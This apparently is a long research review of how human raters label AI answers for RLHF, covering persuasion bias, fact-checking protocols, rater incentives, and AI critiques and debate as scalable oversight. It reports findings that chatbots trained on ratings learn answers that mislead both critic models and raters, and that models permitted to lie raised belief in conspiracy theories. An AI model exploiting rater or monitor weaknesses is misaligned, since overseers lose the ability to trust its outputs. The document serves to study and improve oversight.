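OpenAI's instructions for evaluating InstructGPT ranked truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness, but contractors could rate a slightly less truthful answer higher if it was much more helpful and the subject was not a high-stakes one, such as medical advice, legal advice or a loan application. The sleep question is a request for medical advice, so contractors could not use this exception to rate the widow's story higher.

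But a contractor can follow this ranking only if she knows which answer is less truthful. The instructions in the InstructGPT paper define a truthful answer as one that is accurate and doesn't mislead, but they don't tell contractors to look anything up. For borderline cases, they suggest that contractors ask which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who is trying to help. A contractor who can't tell which answer is accurate might well pick the kinder one.

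Anthropic gave its raters more freedom, mostly letting them decide what "helpful" and "honest" meant. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe how crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. The researchers said that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect much fact-checking, and the crowdworkers often preferred replies with links that did not work. Clicking a link takes seconds, so lack of time is a poor explanation for these choices. The crowdworkers probably either did not click the links or did not mind that they were broken.

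The reward model trained on these labels made a few confident mistakes on a separate test, each time scoring a polished but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. The worst was on a question about US presidential elections. The admission of ignorance came with a suggestion to use Google. The misleading answer included a claim to have searched a government website, and gave the number of electors as 270 and the votes needed to win as 250. (The real numbers are 538 and 270.) The reward model scored the misleading answer much higher. Bai and colleagues note that people had written this example, while the reward model had been trained only on text by language models, which may explain the mistake.

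More recent projects let raters check claims, and some encourage it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset from Nvidia with 40,476 pairs of answers and more than 6,400 raters. Nvidia encouraged the raters to search the internet, for example to check facts, but banned help from language models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes another large preference dataset, whose raters could use both search engines and language models under strict guidelines. The 29 professional raters in *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, could use any tools they needed.

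| Protocol | Looking things up | When a rater cannot choose |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT evaluations | No instruction to do so | Can mark a tie |
| Bai and colleagues | Little fact-checking expected | Training data leaves out the weakest preferences |
| Wang and colleagues | Web search encouraged, language models banned | Can say that neither answer is valid, which removes the pair |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | Search and language models allowed | Researchers discard the pair |
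| *Cheems* | Any tools allowed | Raters discuss it, then refer it to other teams |

These descriptions do not compare labels made with and without a search. Wang and colleagues report that their reward models scored about ten percentage points higher than earlier ones on two standard tests. But their dataset also had harder questions and more specialised raters, so it is unclear whether fact-checking contributed.

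### More time and better access to sources

In the two-weight model, a rater who puts a weight of 0.2 on her own checking picks the widow's story 57% of the time. If more time or a search engine raised that weight to 0.32, she would pick each answer equally often. At 0.5, she would pick the story 39% of the time. More time or a search engine could help with a "studies prove" claim, because she could find a review that contradicts it, but not with the widow's account.

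Giving raters more time for each judgement adds a lot of labour. The raters in *Cheems* each completed about 40 comparisons of three answers in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment typically spent less than three minutes on two answers. At 12 minutes per judgement, having three people judge every pair in Nvidia's dataset would take about 24,300 hours, or 105 working days for a team of 29. This is probably an overestimate, since two answers take less time to compare than three.

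Raters may also not use the extra time to check the answers. Hosking and colleagues told crowdworkers to use Wikipedia or Google, but the workers still missed most of the errors in confident answers. If a rater earns a fixed fee per comparison, every search lowers her hourly pay. A longer time limit could then have no effect, or she could spend the extra minutes rereading the answer she enjoys more.

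A direct test would randomly assign raters three or twelve minutes, with or without a search engine, to compare answers that contain planted errors. None of the published protocols includes such a test, so longer time limits remain a proposal.

Giving raters the sources is much quicker than having them research each claim from scratch. Two early systems that searched the web, OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022), answered questions with quotations from the pages they had found, and raters judged whether the quotations supported the claims.

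But a supported claim can still be false. GopherCite could output the claim that drinking Red Bull gives you wings and quote the company's slogan as evidence. In the sleep example, the widow's answer might quote the manufacturer's website, and a rater who followed the instructions would correctly mark the claim as supported. Bai and colleagues thought such systems represented explicit evidence more faithfully, but they hoped methods independent of human feedback would also help make models honest.

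The weakness comes partly from letting the model choose its own evidence, because it can cite whichever page supports its answer. A developer could instead choose one independent source, such as a systematic review, and show it beside both answers. This would take more work, because someone has to find a good source for each question, and many questions don't have one. It would help only if the rater understood the source. If she can't follow a review full of confidence intervals, she may rely on tone as much as before.

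### Asking about one claim at a time

If a rater dislikes an error in an answer but likes its story slightly more, she picks that answer, and the label doesn't record the error. Zeqiu Wu and colleagues asked raters narrower questions in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards* (2023). The raters marked the passages of an answer that contained errors and classified each error. The researchers then trained separate reward models for different kinds of error.

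Language models trained on ratings of smaller pieces of text made fewer factual errors than models trained on overall preferences. This is the most direct evidence for narrower questions, but the method also made the reward more precise by tying it to the passages at fault. Part of the improvement may have come from that change, even if the raters judged no better than before.

Confident wording can still bias raters when they mark errors, as it seemed to for Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers. Narrow questions may stop raters from knowingly favouring a charming answer over a more accurate one, but they don't stop charm from making errors harder to notice.

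Lambert says finer-grained feedback gives a richer signal but requires more complicated data collection. Nvidia's dataset used a simpler method, with raters giving one overall preference on a six-step scale and a reason of 10 to 50 words. Written reasons are a weak substitute for marking individual errors. The choice-blindness experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* found that people can give plausible reasons for a choice they never made.

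The order of the questions may matter too. OpenAI's rating screen for InstructGPT put an overall score from 1 to 7 above a list of yes-or-no flags for problems like harmful advice and sexual content. The example in the paper has no flag for false claims. A rater who has just given an answer a 6 may be reluctant to find fault with it, just as a bad first impression seemed to make Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers find more errors.

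A developer could ask raters about the facts before asking which answer they prefer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* did something similar to save time, by having language models check pairs with objective answers before people judged them. It does not compare labels collected in the two orders, so this step is also a proposal. Changing the order may have little effect, because a rater has to read the whole answer to find its claims and may have a favourite by the time she finishes.

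Dividing the work between two people could avoid this. The first would see and mark only a plain list of claims, such as "a widow slept well after a week on the capsules", without the funeral or the birdsong. The second would read the full answers with those marks beside them and choose the better one. Someone would have to write the lists, and a bad list could leave out an important claim.

### A "cannot verify" option

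Most labelling tasks push raters to choose even when they don't know which answer is accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues review survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, either to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option to such surveys changed the answers dramatically. This suggests that raters would use a similar option, but not that the remaining labels would be more accurate.

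In existing protocols, a tie means that the two answers are about equally good, and "neither response is valid" means that both are bad. No option is accurate for a rater who suspects that one answer is much better but can't tell which.

Whether the labels improve depends on who uses the new option. Suppose 57 of 100 raters would choose the widow's story and 43 would choose the hedged answer. If 30 of the story's supporters and 10 of the hedged answer's supporters instead say that they cannot verify the claims, the hedged answer wins by 33 votes to 27, or 55% of the remaining votes. But the raters who preferred the hedged answer may be the most aware of what they can't check. If 25 of them and only 10 of the story's supporters use the option, the story wins by 47 votes to 18, or 72%.

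How the developer handles pairs marked "cannot verify" matters as much. Wang and colleagues remove a pair if even one of its three to five raters says that neither answer is valid. Suppose a developer used the same rule for "cannot verify", and each rater independently had a 20% chance of choosing it. The developer would lose 49% of such pairs with three raters and 67% with five. The dataset would then contain few examples on the subjects where claims are hardest to check, and the reward model would have to score answers on those subjects using what it had learned from other subjects.

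Attaching the option to each claim, instead of to the whole comparison, would avoid this loss, because the rater could say that she cannot verify a claim and still choose an answer. The form should also record her reason, to separate faults in the answer, such as a missing source, from limits of the rater, such as running out of time or not understanding the source. Claims in the second group should go to an expert. No trial has yet shown that this design would improve preference labels.

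### Choosing and paying raters

Developers have often selected raters for qualities other than skill at checking facts. OpenAI chose InstructGPT's contractors partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, with a rough minimum of 75% agreement on ranking answers and on flagging sensitive text. Anthropic identified about 20 crowdworkers who had produced about 80% of its data, then chose which to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. Its crowdworkers and researchers agreed on only about 63% of roughly 320 pairs of answers, although Bai and colleagues suspected the sample was unrepresentative.

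Nvidia required raters to have a relevant degree for questions on science and mathematics, and experience as software engineers for questions on code. Expertise should help a rater recognise a false claim without looking it up. The researchers who rated answers on SciArena were less impressed by irrelevant citations than visitors to Search Arena were, but the two sites also differed in other ways.

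Another choice is whether the person who asks the question should also judge the answers, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did. Lambert credits John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, with inspiring him to consider this. Separating the two roles might reduce sycophancy, but it makes long conversations impractical because the person writing the next message would have to wait for someone else to choose the reply.

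Developers can also test raters by mixing in questions with known answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these test questions need clear answers and must look like the rest of the task. Raters who can spot the test questions can put effort into only those.

One experiment compared two kinds of test question. Ninety paid participants from the recruitment site Prolific each judged nine pairs of answers, two of which were tests. Half the participants saw ordinary test pairs with a clear answer. The other half saw the same pairs with an instruction to pick a particular answer, like the attention checks in surveys. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half their basic pay by passing both tests.

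| Type of test question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs: passed both tests | Failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pair with a clear answer | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Attention check | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary pairs separated good raters from bad ones slightly better. But a gap of 11 percentage points is less than one question out of seven, and with about 45 people in each group, chance could explain the difference between the two kinds of test. Participants were also choosing the safer answer to prompts about things like smuggling weapons. The safer answer is often obvious from reading the answers, while a false medical claim is harder to spot.

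Liu and colleagues chose as test questions the pairs on which a reward model was most certain. This worked for their purpose, because people usually agree with reward models on such pairs. But if a reward model has learned to favour moving stories, it may be most certain about pairs where a moving story wins. Raters would then pass the test by sharing the model's bias. A test of whether raters resist persuasive features should use pairs where an expert has established the right answer and the wrong answer is more appealing.

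A bonus for accuracy can motivate raters to check an answer, but it doesn't give them the means to do so. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, people earned twice as much for a correct verdict, yet after the model's training they accepted most of its wrong answers. The experiment doesn't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because both groups could earn it.

Liu and colleagues also analyse bonuses mathematically. As a test becomes more precise with more questions, a rater can relax until she is only just good enough to pass. To keep her effort at the desired level, the company has to raise the pass mark, so some good raters still miss the bonus through bad luck. In their model, the chance of a good rater missing it shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of test questions. Going from 100 to 400 questions cuts that chance by a little more than half.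 If raters' effort stayed the same, adding questions would quickly bring it close to zero.

### Showing a rater the same pair twice

Test questions need known answers, which many preference tasks lack. A developer can still show a rater the same pair twice and see whether she makes the same choice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare this with having an expert audit the labels. They assume that a rater judges a share η of pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. Her chances of agreeing with the expert and with her own earlier choice are then

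agreement with the expert = 1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2)

agreement with herself = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

Here p is the probability that a careful rater prefers the first answer, and q is the probability that the expert does. A careful rater changes her mind with probability δ/2.

If careful raters and the expert each prefer the first answer 70% of the time, a rater who is always careful will agree with the expert on 58% of such pairs, and one who always flips a coin will agree on 50%. On three of the four datasets the paper examined, an expert would need to check between 100 and 500 labels per rater to tell these two kinds of rater apart, even under optimistic assumptions. Showing a rater the same pair twice is more informative. If δ is 0.2, the careful rater repeats her choice 90% of the time and the coin-flipper 50%.

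Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 others in between so that raters don't remember their choice. They estimate that repeating 5% of a $5,000 labelling task would cost $250. They also suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. With 20 repeats and the same δ, a careful rater would repeat her earlier choice about 18 times and a rater choosing at random 10 times, so the test would usually catch the random rater. But someone who guesses on a fifth of pairs would match about 16 times, which is hard to distinguish from 18.

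Having raters judge the same pair twice can reveal carelessness but not bias, and removing inconsistent raters can make a shared bias worse. Suppose 40 of 100 raters always choose the widow's story, while the other 60 sometimes check the claims and choose the hedged answer 72% of the time. The story gets 57% of the votes. The first group is perfectly consistent, but raters in the second repeat their choice only about 60% of the time. A developer who kept only the consistent raters would keep the first 40, and the story's share would rise to 100%. A rater who opened the link the second time and corrected her mistake would also count as inconsistent.

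Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts, but this result needs similar care. It comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The researchers measured inconsistency by theme rather than with repeated prompts, comparing how much a person's ratings varied within one theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. A rater who saw real differences between two prompts about privacy would therefore look less consistent.

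They then split the raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half, repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt, and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from all the raters, using only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The paper doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

The more consistent raters also scored prompts as more harmful, by about 13 points on average, so filtering out the others would have made the ratings stricter but not necessarily more accurate. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also found that raters' backgrounds and personalities hardly predicted their inconsistency, so a developer would struggle to screen out inconsistent raters before labelling begins.

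### A form for the supplement question

For the sleep question, a developer could give raters an independent source, questions about single claims and a "cannot verify" option. In this invented example, the rater has 12 minutes and sees the two answers beside a recent review of trials of the supplement. She starts by marking the claims.

| Claim | Answer | Source in the answer | Rater's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
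| The trials are small | Hedged | Linked review | Supported |
| Some people fall asleep a little sooner | Hedged | Linked review | Supported |
| The effect may not last | Hedged | Linked review | Cannot verify: ran out of time |
| A widow slept after a week on the capsules | Story | None | Cannot verify: no source |
| "Studies prove" that the supplement works | Story | None | Contradicted by the supplied review |

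The form then asks three questions about the answers as a whole:

- Which answer is more accurate? She picks the hedged one.
- Which would the user rather read tonight? She picks the story.
- Which should the chatbot give? She picks the hedged one, although on the old form she had picked the story.

The developer learns from the second question that the hedged answer needs a warmer voice, and can have someone rewrite it without changing its claims.

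If the form raised raters' weight on their own checking from 0.2 to 0.5, the share who chose the story would fall from 57% to 39%. Training could make the difference much larger. With β at 0.1 and a model that initially wrote either answer equally often, the story would make up about 1% of the model's answers after training, instead of 95%. A smaller improvement might not be enough. If the weight rose only to 0.3, 51% of raters would still choose the story, and training would increase its share of the model's answers from 50% to 62%.

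These figures rest on invented weights, so the developer should test the form before relying on it. Half of the raters could use the form and half could make the usual single choice, on pairs like those in the audit, with emotional versions and planted errors. The form would be working if the raters using it caught more errors and were less likely to call the emotional version more accurate, even if they still said that the user would rather read it.

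The developer must also decide how much each mark should count. If a contradicted claim lowers an answer's score a lot and an uncheckable one doesn't lower it at all, a model could learn to drop "studies prove" and keep the anecdote about the widow. If every claim without a source counts as false, it could learn to attach a link to everything, like the agent with the long logs in Lang and colleagues' example. A reasonable rule might be to penalise a missing source only when the answer uses the claim as evidence. The anecdote about the widow would then lower the score of an answer that recommends capsules, but not of a short story about grief.

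## Labelling protocols that give raters AI critiques or debates

A form that asks about individual claims still leaves the rater to check them. A developer can give her a second language model to help by pointing out flaws in an answer, finding sources or arguing for the other answer. For example, she might read the widow's story alongside a note that "studies prove" refers to no particular study. Her choice would then depend less on how well the story is told.

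Researchers call giving raters AI critiques or debates scalable or amplified oversight. Most of them want to help people judge AI output that is too long or difficult to check unaided, so they measure whether people find errors or reach correct answers. In the two-weight model, these measurements are evidence about a, the weight on accuracy, but they provide much less evidence about c, the weight on emotional tone and other persuasive features.

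### When the helper persuades too

Like the response being rated, an AI critique is written by a language model. A rater who cannot check the critique may trust it because it sounds confident, which is the problem the critique was supposed to solve.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a critique shifts the rater's log-odds by 0.8 towards whichever answer it favours. Without a critique, she picks the widow's story 57% of the time. A critique that favours the hedged answer lowers this to 38%, and one that favours the story raises it to 75%. If 78% of critiques favour the hedged answer, she picks the story 46% of the time on average, so the hedged answer now wins more often. But if the critic model is also biased towards moving stories, and only 40% of its critiques favour the hedged answer, she picks the story 60% of the time, more often than she would without critiques.

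A critic model that is usually right can still do harm on the kinds of answer it usually gets wrong. Training makes this worse, because a chatbot earns high rewards for answers that mislead both the critic and the rater.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) shows how persuasive a one-sided helper can be. In the study, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued either for or against it. When prompts allowed lying, several leading models could raise belief as well as lower it, and the truth had no consistent advantage. Participants rated the models that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and collaborative than the ones that debunked it, so a developer cannot judge a helper by how much raters like it. Later corrections reversed the false beliefs,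 which is a reason to let raters hear from both sides.

### Critiques of summaries and code

Critiques work best when a flaw is hard to find but easy to confirm. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested this at OpenAI with summaries of one aspect of a text. In one example, a summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting is a video game. Anyone who has the story can quickly confirm this.

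Labellers listed every flaw they could find in a summary. In one condition, they also saw up to eight critiques from a model and could adopt any of them with a click. Some summaries were deliberately misleading, each with a flaw that its writer had tried to hide. Labellers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them.

The writers of the misleading summaries also judged whether the labellers' other criticisms were valid. They accepted 71% of those made with help and 73% of those made without, so help did not noticeably raise the share of invalid criticisms. But assisted labellers made more criticisms overall, so they also made more invalid ones. The published averages imply about 0.96 valid and 0.39 invalid criticisms per summary with help, and 0.62 valid and 0.23 invalid without.

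Saunders and colleagues asked labellers to look for flaws rather than choose between two answers. They had first tried a comparison task and found it harder to work with. Their result is good evidence that critiques help people notice errors, but it doesn't show that people then choose the better answer.

OpenAI later applied the method to code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and describe each one. The contractors then rated critiques of the altered programs, and the researchers used these ratings to train a critic model, CriticGPT, with RLHF.

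Critiques can have persuasive features too, and the inserted bugs give contractors at least one fact to check a critique against. The researchers expected that without a known bug, style would affect the ratings and contractors might struggle to judge critiques that made obscure claims. Contractors did agree less about critiques of unaltered programs, and critic models trained only on those ratings performed much worse.

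CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. But it also reported many more imaginary bugs and trivial faults. When reviewers edited its critiques, they wrote more complete reviews than they did alone, and their rate of false alarms was between CriticGPT's and that of reviewers working alone.

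McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones. The researchers could adjust this balance by changing how strongly they favoured longer critiques, but they did not know which balance would produce the best training labels.

One test of CriticGPT used real training data for ChatGPT, most of it unrelated to code. CriticGPT looked for problems in answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported one, a person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

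The gap between 24% and 6% probably exaggerates the benefit. The higher figure covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and those answers may already have been worse. Some reviewers may also have lowered a rating because the critique sounded right. The inserted bugs are better evidence because the researchers knew they existed.

The researchers also did not train a chatbot on labels made with critiques. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better chatbot, but acknowledged that critic models might introduce consistent new biases while removing some human ones.

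On the sleep question, an AI critic could point out that the widow's story has no source, which a rater can confirm at a glance. It could also falsely claim that the journal had withdrawn the review cited in the hedged answer. A rater who did not open the link would then reject the accurate answer.

### Explanations compared with sources

A helper can also show the rater evidence and let her draw her own conclusion. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared this with giving people a verdict and an explanation in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. Eighty crowdworkers each judged whether 20 claims, written to fool readers, were true. Different groups received no help, ten Wikipedia paragraphs, an explanation by ChatGPT, or both the paragraphs and an explanation. ChatGPT's verdicts were right for 78% of the claims.

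The table gives the share of claims that people judged correctly.

| Help | When ChatGPT's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Verdict with explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People were about equally accurate with the paragraphs (73%) and with ChatGPT's explanation (74%). They were faster with the explanation, taking about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people with no help. Some said the explanation looked convincing, especially because it quoted Wikipedia, even when the quotation or reasoning was faulty.

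If the percentages in the table stay the same, explanations beat paragraphs only when more than about 70% of the verdicts are right. This threshold is a rough estimate because each group had only 16 people. ChatGPT's accuracy was slightly above it in this experiment. Newer models make fewer mistakes on claims like these, but may fall below 70% accuracy on harder questions.

Adding the paragraphs to the explanation did not solve the problem. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who had both were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who had only the paragraphs. The two groups spent equally long, so the people who had both probably read the paragraphs, but ChatGPT's verdict may still have influenced them.

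*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test at Google DeepMind. Crowdworkers judged whether single sentences from the company's Gemini chatbot were accurate. An AI model searched the web for each sentence, selected quotations, explained its reasoning, and gave a verdict and a confidence level. The researchers showed different parts of this output to different groups.

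The study focused on 280 sentences about which the AI model was unsure. When the model's verdict was right, people who saw only its search results and selected quotations judged 79.3% of sentences correctly, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%. The people who received help had not seen the verdict, so it could not mislead them, and the quotations may have been useful even when the model had drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

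People who also saw the reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong. The form included warnings in several places that the information could be misleading. Warnings therefore seem to be a weak remedy, and leaving out the verdict seems better.

The researchers also tried combining the AI model with raters, using the model's verdict when it was confident and the raters' majority verdict on the other sentences. This was right 91.3% of the time when raters had seen the quotations and 89.3% when they had no help, compared with 87.7% for the model alone. However, the ratings with quotations came from a later round, and raters from the same pool improved with practice. In a still later round, the combination reached 90.3% without help, so practice may explain part of the gain from quotations.

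By that last round, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing raters the model's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers must keep adapting the help as raters improve. A protocol that works for new crowdworkers could make experienced ones less accurate.

### Why debate trials disagree

In debate, two advocates argue opposing sides and a judge picks between them. The method rests on the hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so that debaters who try to win will tell the truth. Trials of the kind Irving and Askell called for have had mixed results.

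In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a text wrote one convincing argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Seeing both arguments did not help people who had not read the full text choose the right answer.

A single exchange gives neither side a chance to reply, so the team added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Sixteen judges had up to five minutes for each judgement and could consult the story. They always saw short extracts that the writers had chosen, but saw the arguments for only some questions. With the extracts alone, they chose correctly 74.8% of the time and wrongly 17.5%. With the arguments and counter-arguments added, the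 figures were 72.2% and 20.7%. (In the remaining cases, they declined to choose.)

The difference was not statistically significant, so the arguments may have done no harm, but nothing suggests they helped. The extracts themselves had improved accuracy in the earlier study. This fits the fact-checking experiments, in which people did well with evidence and gained less from being told what to conclude.

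Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, found a clear benefit from debate with a different design. Their judges could not read the story and saw only what the debaters wrote and quoted, but they could ask questions and decide when to stop. Most of the debaters were experienced members of a university debating team. The researchers compared debate with what they call consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single advocate who argues for the wrong answer half of the time.

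| Who argued | Judge's accuracy with one advocate | With a debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |

The two teams' results are compatible. Debate helped judges who would otherwise have depended on one unreliable advocate, but not those who already had the story and a selection of quotations from both sides. Michael and colleagues did not test judges with quotations alone, so their experiment doesn't show how much the arguments contributed. They also collected the one-advocate sessions later in the project, with a somewhat different mix of people, which makes the ten-point gain less certain.

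A labelling task falls between the two designs. The rater usually has no independent source, as in the second experiment, but she already sees two answers. If they contradict each other, she has something like the opening statements of a debate. She does not see a reply, such as a note defending the hedged answer by pointing out that its linked review covers the studies the other answer alludes to.

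### How strong debaters change the result

Human debaters who argued alone for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was much worse at this, and judges chose correctly in 87% of the sessions in which it argued for the wrong answer. This partly explains why adding an opponent did not help when GPT-4 did the arguing, since judges could usually reject its wrong answers without hearing a rebuttal. GPT-4 also quoted less of the story and often repeated the same quotations.

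In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, AI systems persuaded people better than elite human debaters did, so GPT-4's clumsiness is no longer a reliable guide to how well AI systems argue. If current systems can argue for a wrong answer as well as the students did, the results with human debaters may be more relevant. McAleese and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues in which judges tended to be more accurate when the AI debaters were more persuasive. A better debater can argue more effectively for either side, but the one defending the true answer also has better evidence.

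Debate did not remove the effect of style. Michael and colleagues listed persuasion by rhetoric and style as a reason for 8% of wrong judgements, both after debates and after sessions with one advocate, which is about two sessions in each case. Other causes were more common in debates. The judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater in 38% of the errors, and the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition in 29%. The questions were about science-fiction stories, on which judges had no strong views. The questions and the setting would have given a debater little chance to exploit, for example, a tired reader's wish to sleep.

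The experiment by Jain and colleagues also included a simple AI debate. Raters saw two versions of the AI model's full output, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. The debate didn't help raters when the model's own verdict was right or hurt them when it was wrong, and they may have ignored it. Si and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they showed people explanations for both sides. This protected people from wrong verdicts but left them less accurate when the single explanation would have been right.

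### What verified quotations make checkable

In the debates with human advocates, the judge could rely on quotations from the story without trusting the debaters, because the software confirmed that the quoted words appeared in the story and highlighted them in yellow. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, of which 250 could be quotations.

Highlighting shows the judge that the story contains the quoted words, so the judge only has to decide whether they support the debater's conclusion. An invented quotation, like those in Wen and colleagues' experiment, would not be highlighted.

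The highlighting doesn't show what a debater has left out. Suppose a review of the sleep supplement says in one sentence that people fell asleep sooner in the first week, and in the next that the effect had disappeared by the fourth. An advocate for the widow's story could quote only the first sentence, and the software would correctly mark it as genuine. An opponent with access to the same review could quote the second.

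Missing evidence was the main problem in sessions with a lone advocate. In 52% of wrong judgements after these sessions, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest advocate. Lone advocates supplied more quoted text per round than the two debaters did together, so more quotations do not guarantee a better judgement if one side selects all of them.

This method also cannot verify a claim that has no source, such as the widow's. But a rater would see her story in plain text beside highlighted sentences from a review, and might give it less weight as evidence. None of these trials compared a moving anecdote with a verified quotation, so this remains a guess.

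### Trials with newer models

Two trials from 2026 tested showing raters several possible answers instead of one verdict. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) took the questions where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was least confident and gave people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%.

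Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, though the smaller rise could be chance. The researchers also had the model split questions into smaller ones and pass the uncertain parts to people. This helped with some factual and reading questions but not at all with detecting deception, perhaps because the smaller questions were about the topic of a conversation rather than whether the speaker was deceptive.

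For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 crowdworkers on 3,957 questions about facts, reasoning, bias, deception and unsafe plans by AI agents. In one condition, people saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, each with a short rationale. The researchers shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence so people would not just follow its first choice. In another condition, Google's Gemini split each question into parts and suggested answers to the parts it was confident about.

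The errors changed when raters had help, but average accuracy hardly did. Majority verdicts were right 62.5% of the time without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's candidates and 64.5% with Gemini's parts.

| Questions | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet wrong | 36.7% right | 20.6% right |
| Gemini wrong | 36.2% right | 21.8% right |

On questions the models answered correctly, people's accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet's help and 11.5 points with Gemini's. Their answers became more like the models' answers, both right and wrong. People corrected Sonnet on 12.7% of all questions without help, but on only about 7% with Sonnet's help.

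Hiding the model's ranking didn't prevent this. On one set of questions about deception, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another candidate was right, only 11% of people who picked a listed candidate picked the right one. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet ranked first, so something in the answers or their rationales must have drawn them to wrong ones. With Gemini, people often had little to do except review, and on one set of questions it had already filled in 96% of the parts.

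Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons, so differences between the groups of raters could explain some of the change. Neither helper could search the web, which may be why Sonnet's candidates lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on one set of factual questions. The earlier trial by Xu and colleagues used questions that people usually got wrong without help, which left fewer correct judgements to lose. This may be why Shi and colleagues' result looks worse than that trial's, which found no loss when the model was wrong.

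Losing raters' independent corrections may matter more for training than the average result. Developers hire human raters partly to catch errors that models miss. If AI help makes raters repeat a model's errors, checks for agreement between raters won't reveal the problem, just as they don't reveal other shared biases. Asking raters for their own verdict before showing them the model's would at least preserve a record of their independent judgment, although none of these trials tested that step.

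### AI models as raters

A developer might instead let an AI model choose the better answer. A model doesn't get tired and can read a long source in seconds, but it can still respond to style. In the experiments above, chatbots acting as judges favoured the more agreeable of two answers far more often than people did, and AI judges reacted more to how references looked than to whether their links worked.

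AI raters can be more accurate than crowdworkers at checking facts. In a study by Jain and colleagues, an AI model that searched the web judged 87.7% of sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority verdicts of unassisted people in the first round. On the 280 sentences where the model was unsure, however, those people were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%.

A second AI model is of limited help as a check, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Shi and colleagues measured how closely two raters' errors coincided, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means they err on exactly the same questions. The figure was 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 for people and a model. A referee who always picked the right answer when either rater had it would be right 74.9% of the time with the two models and 78–79% with one model and people.

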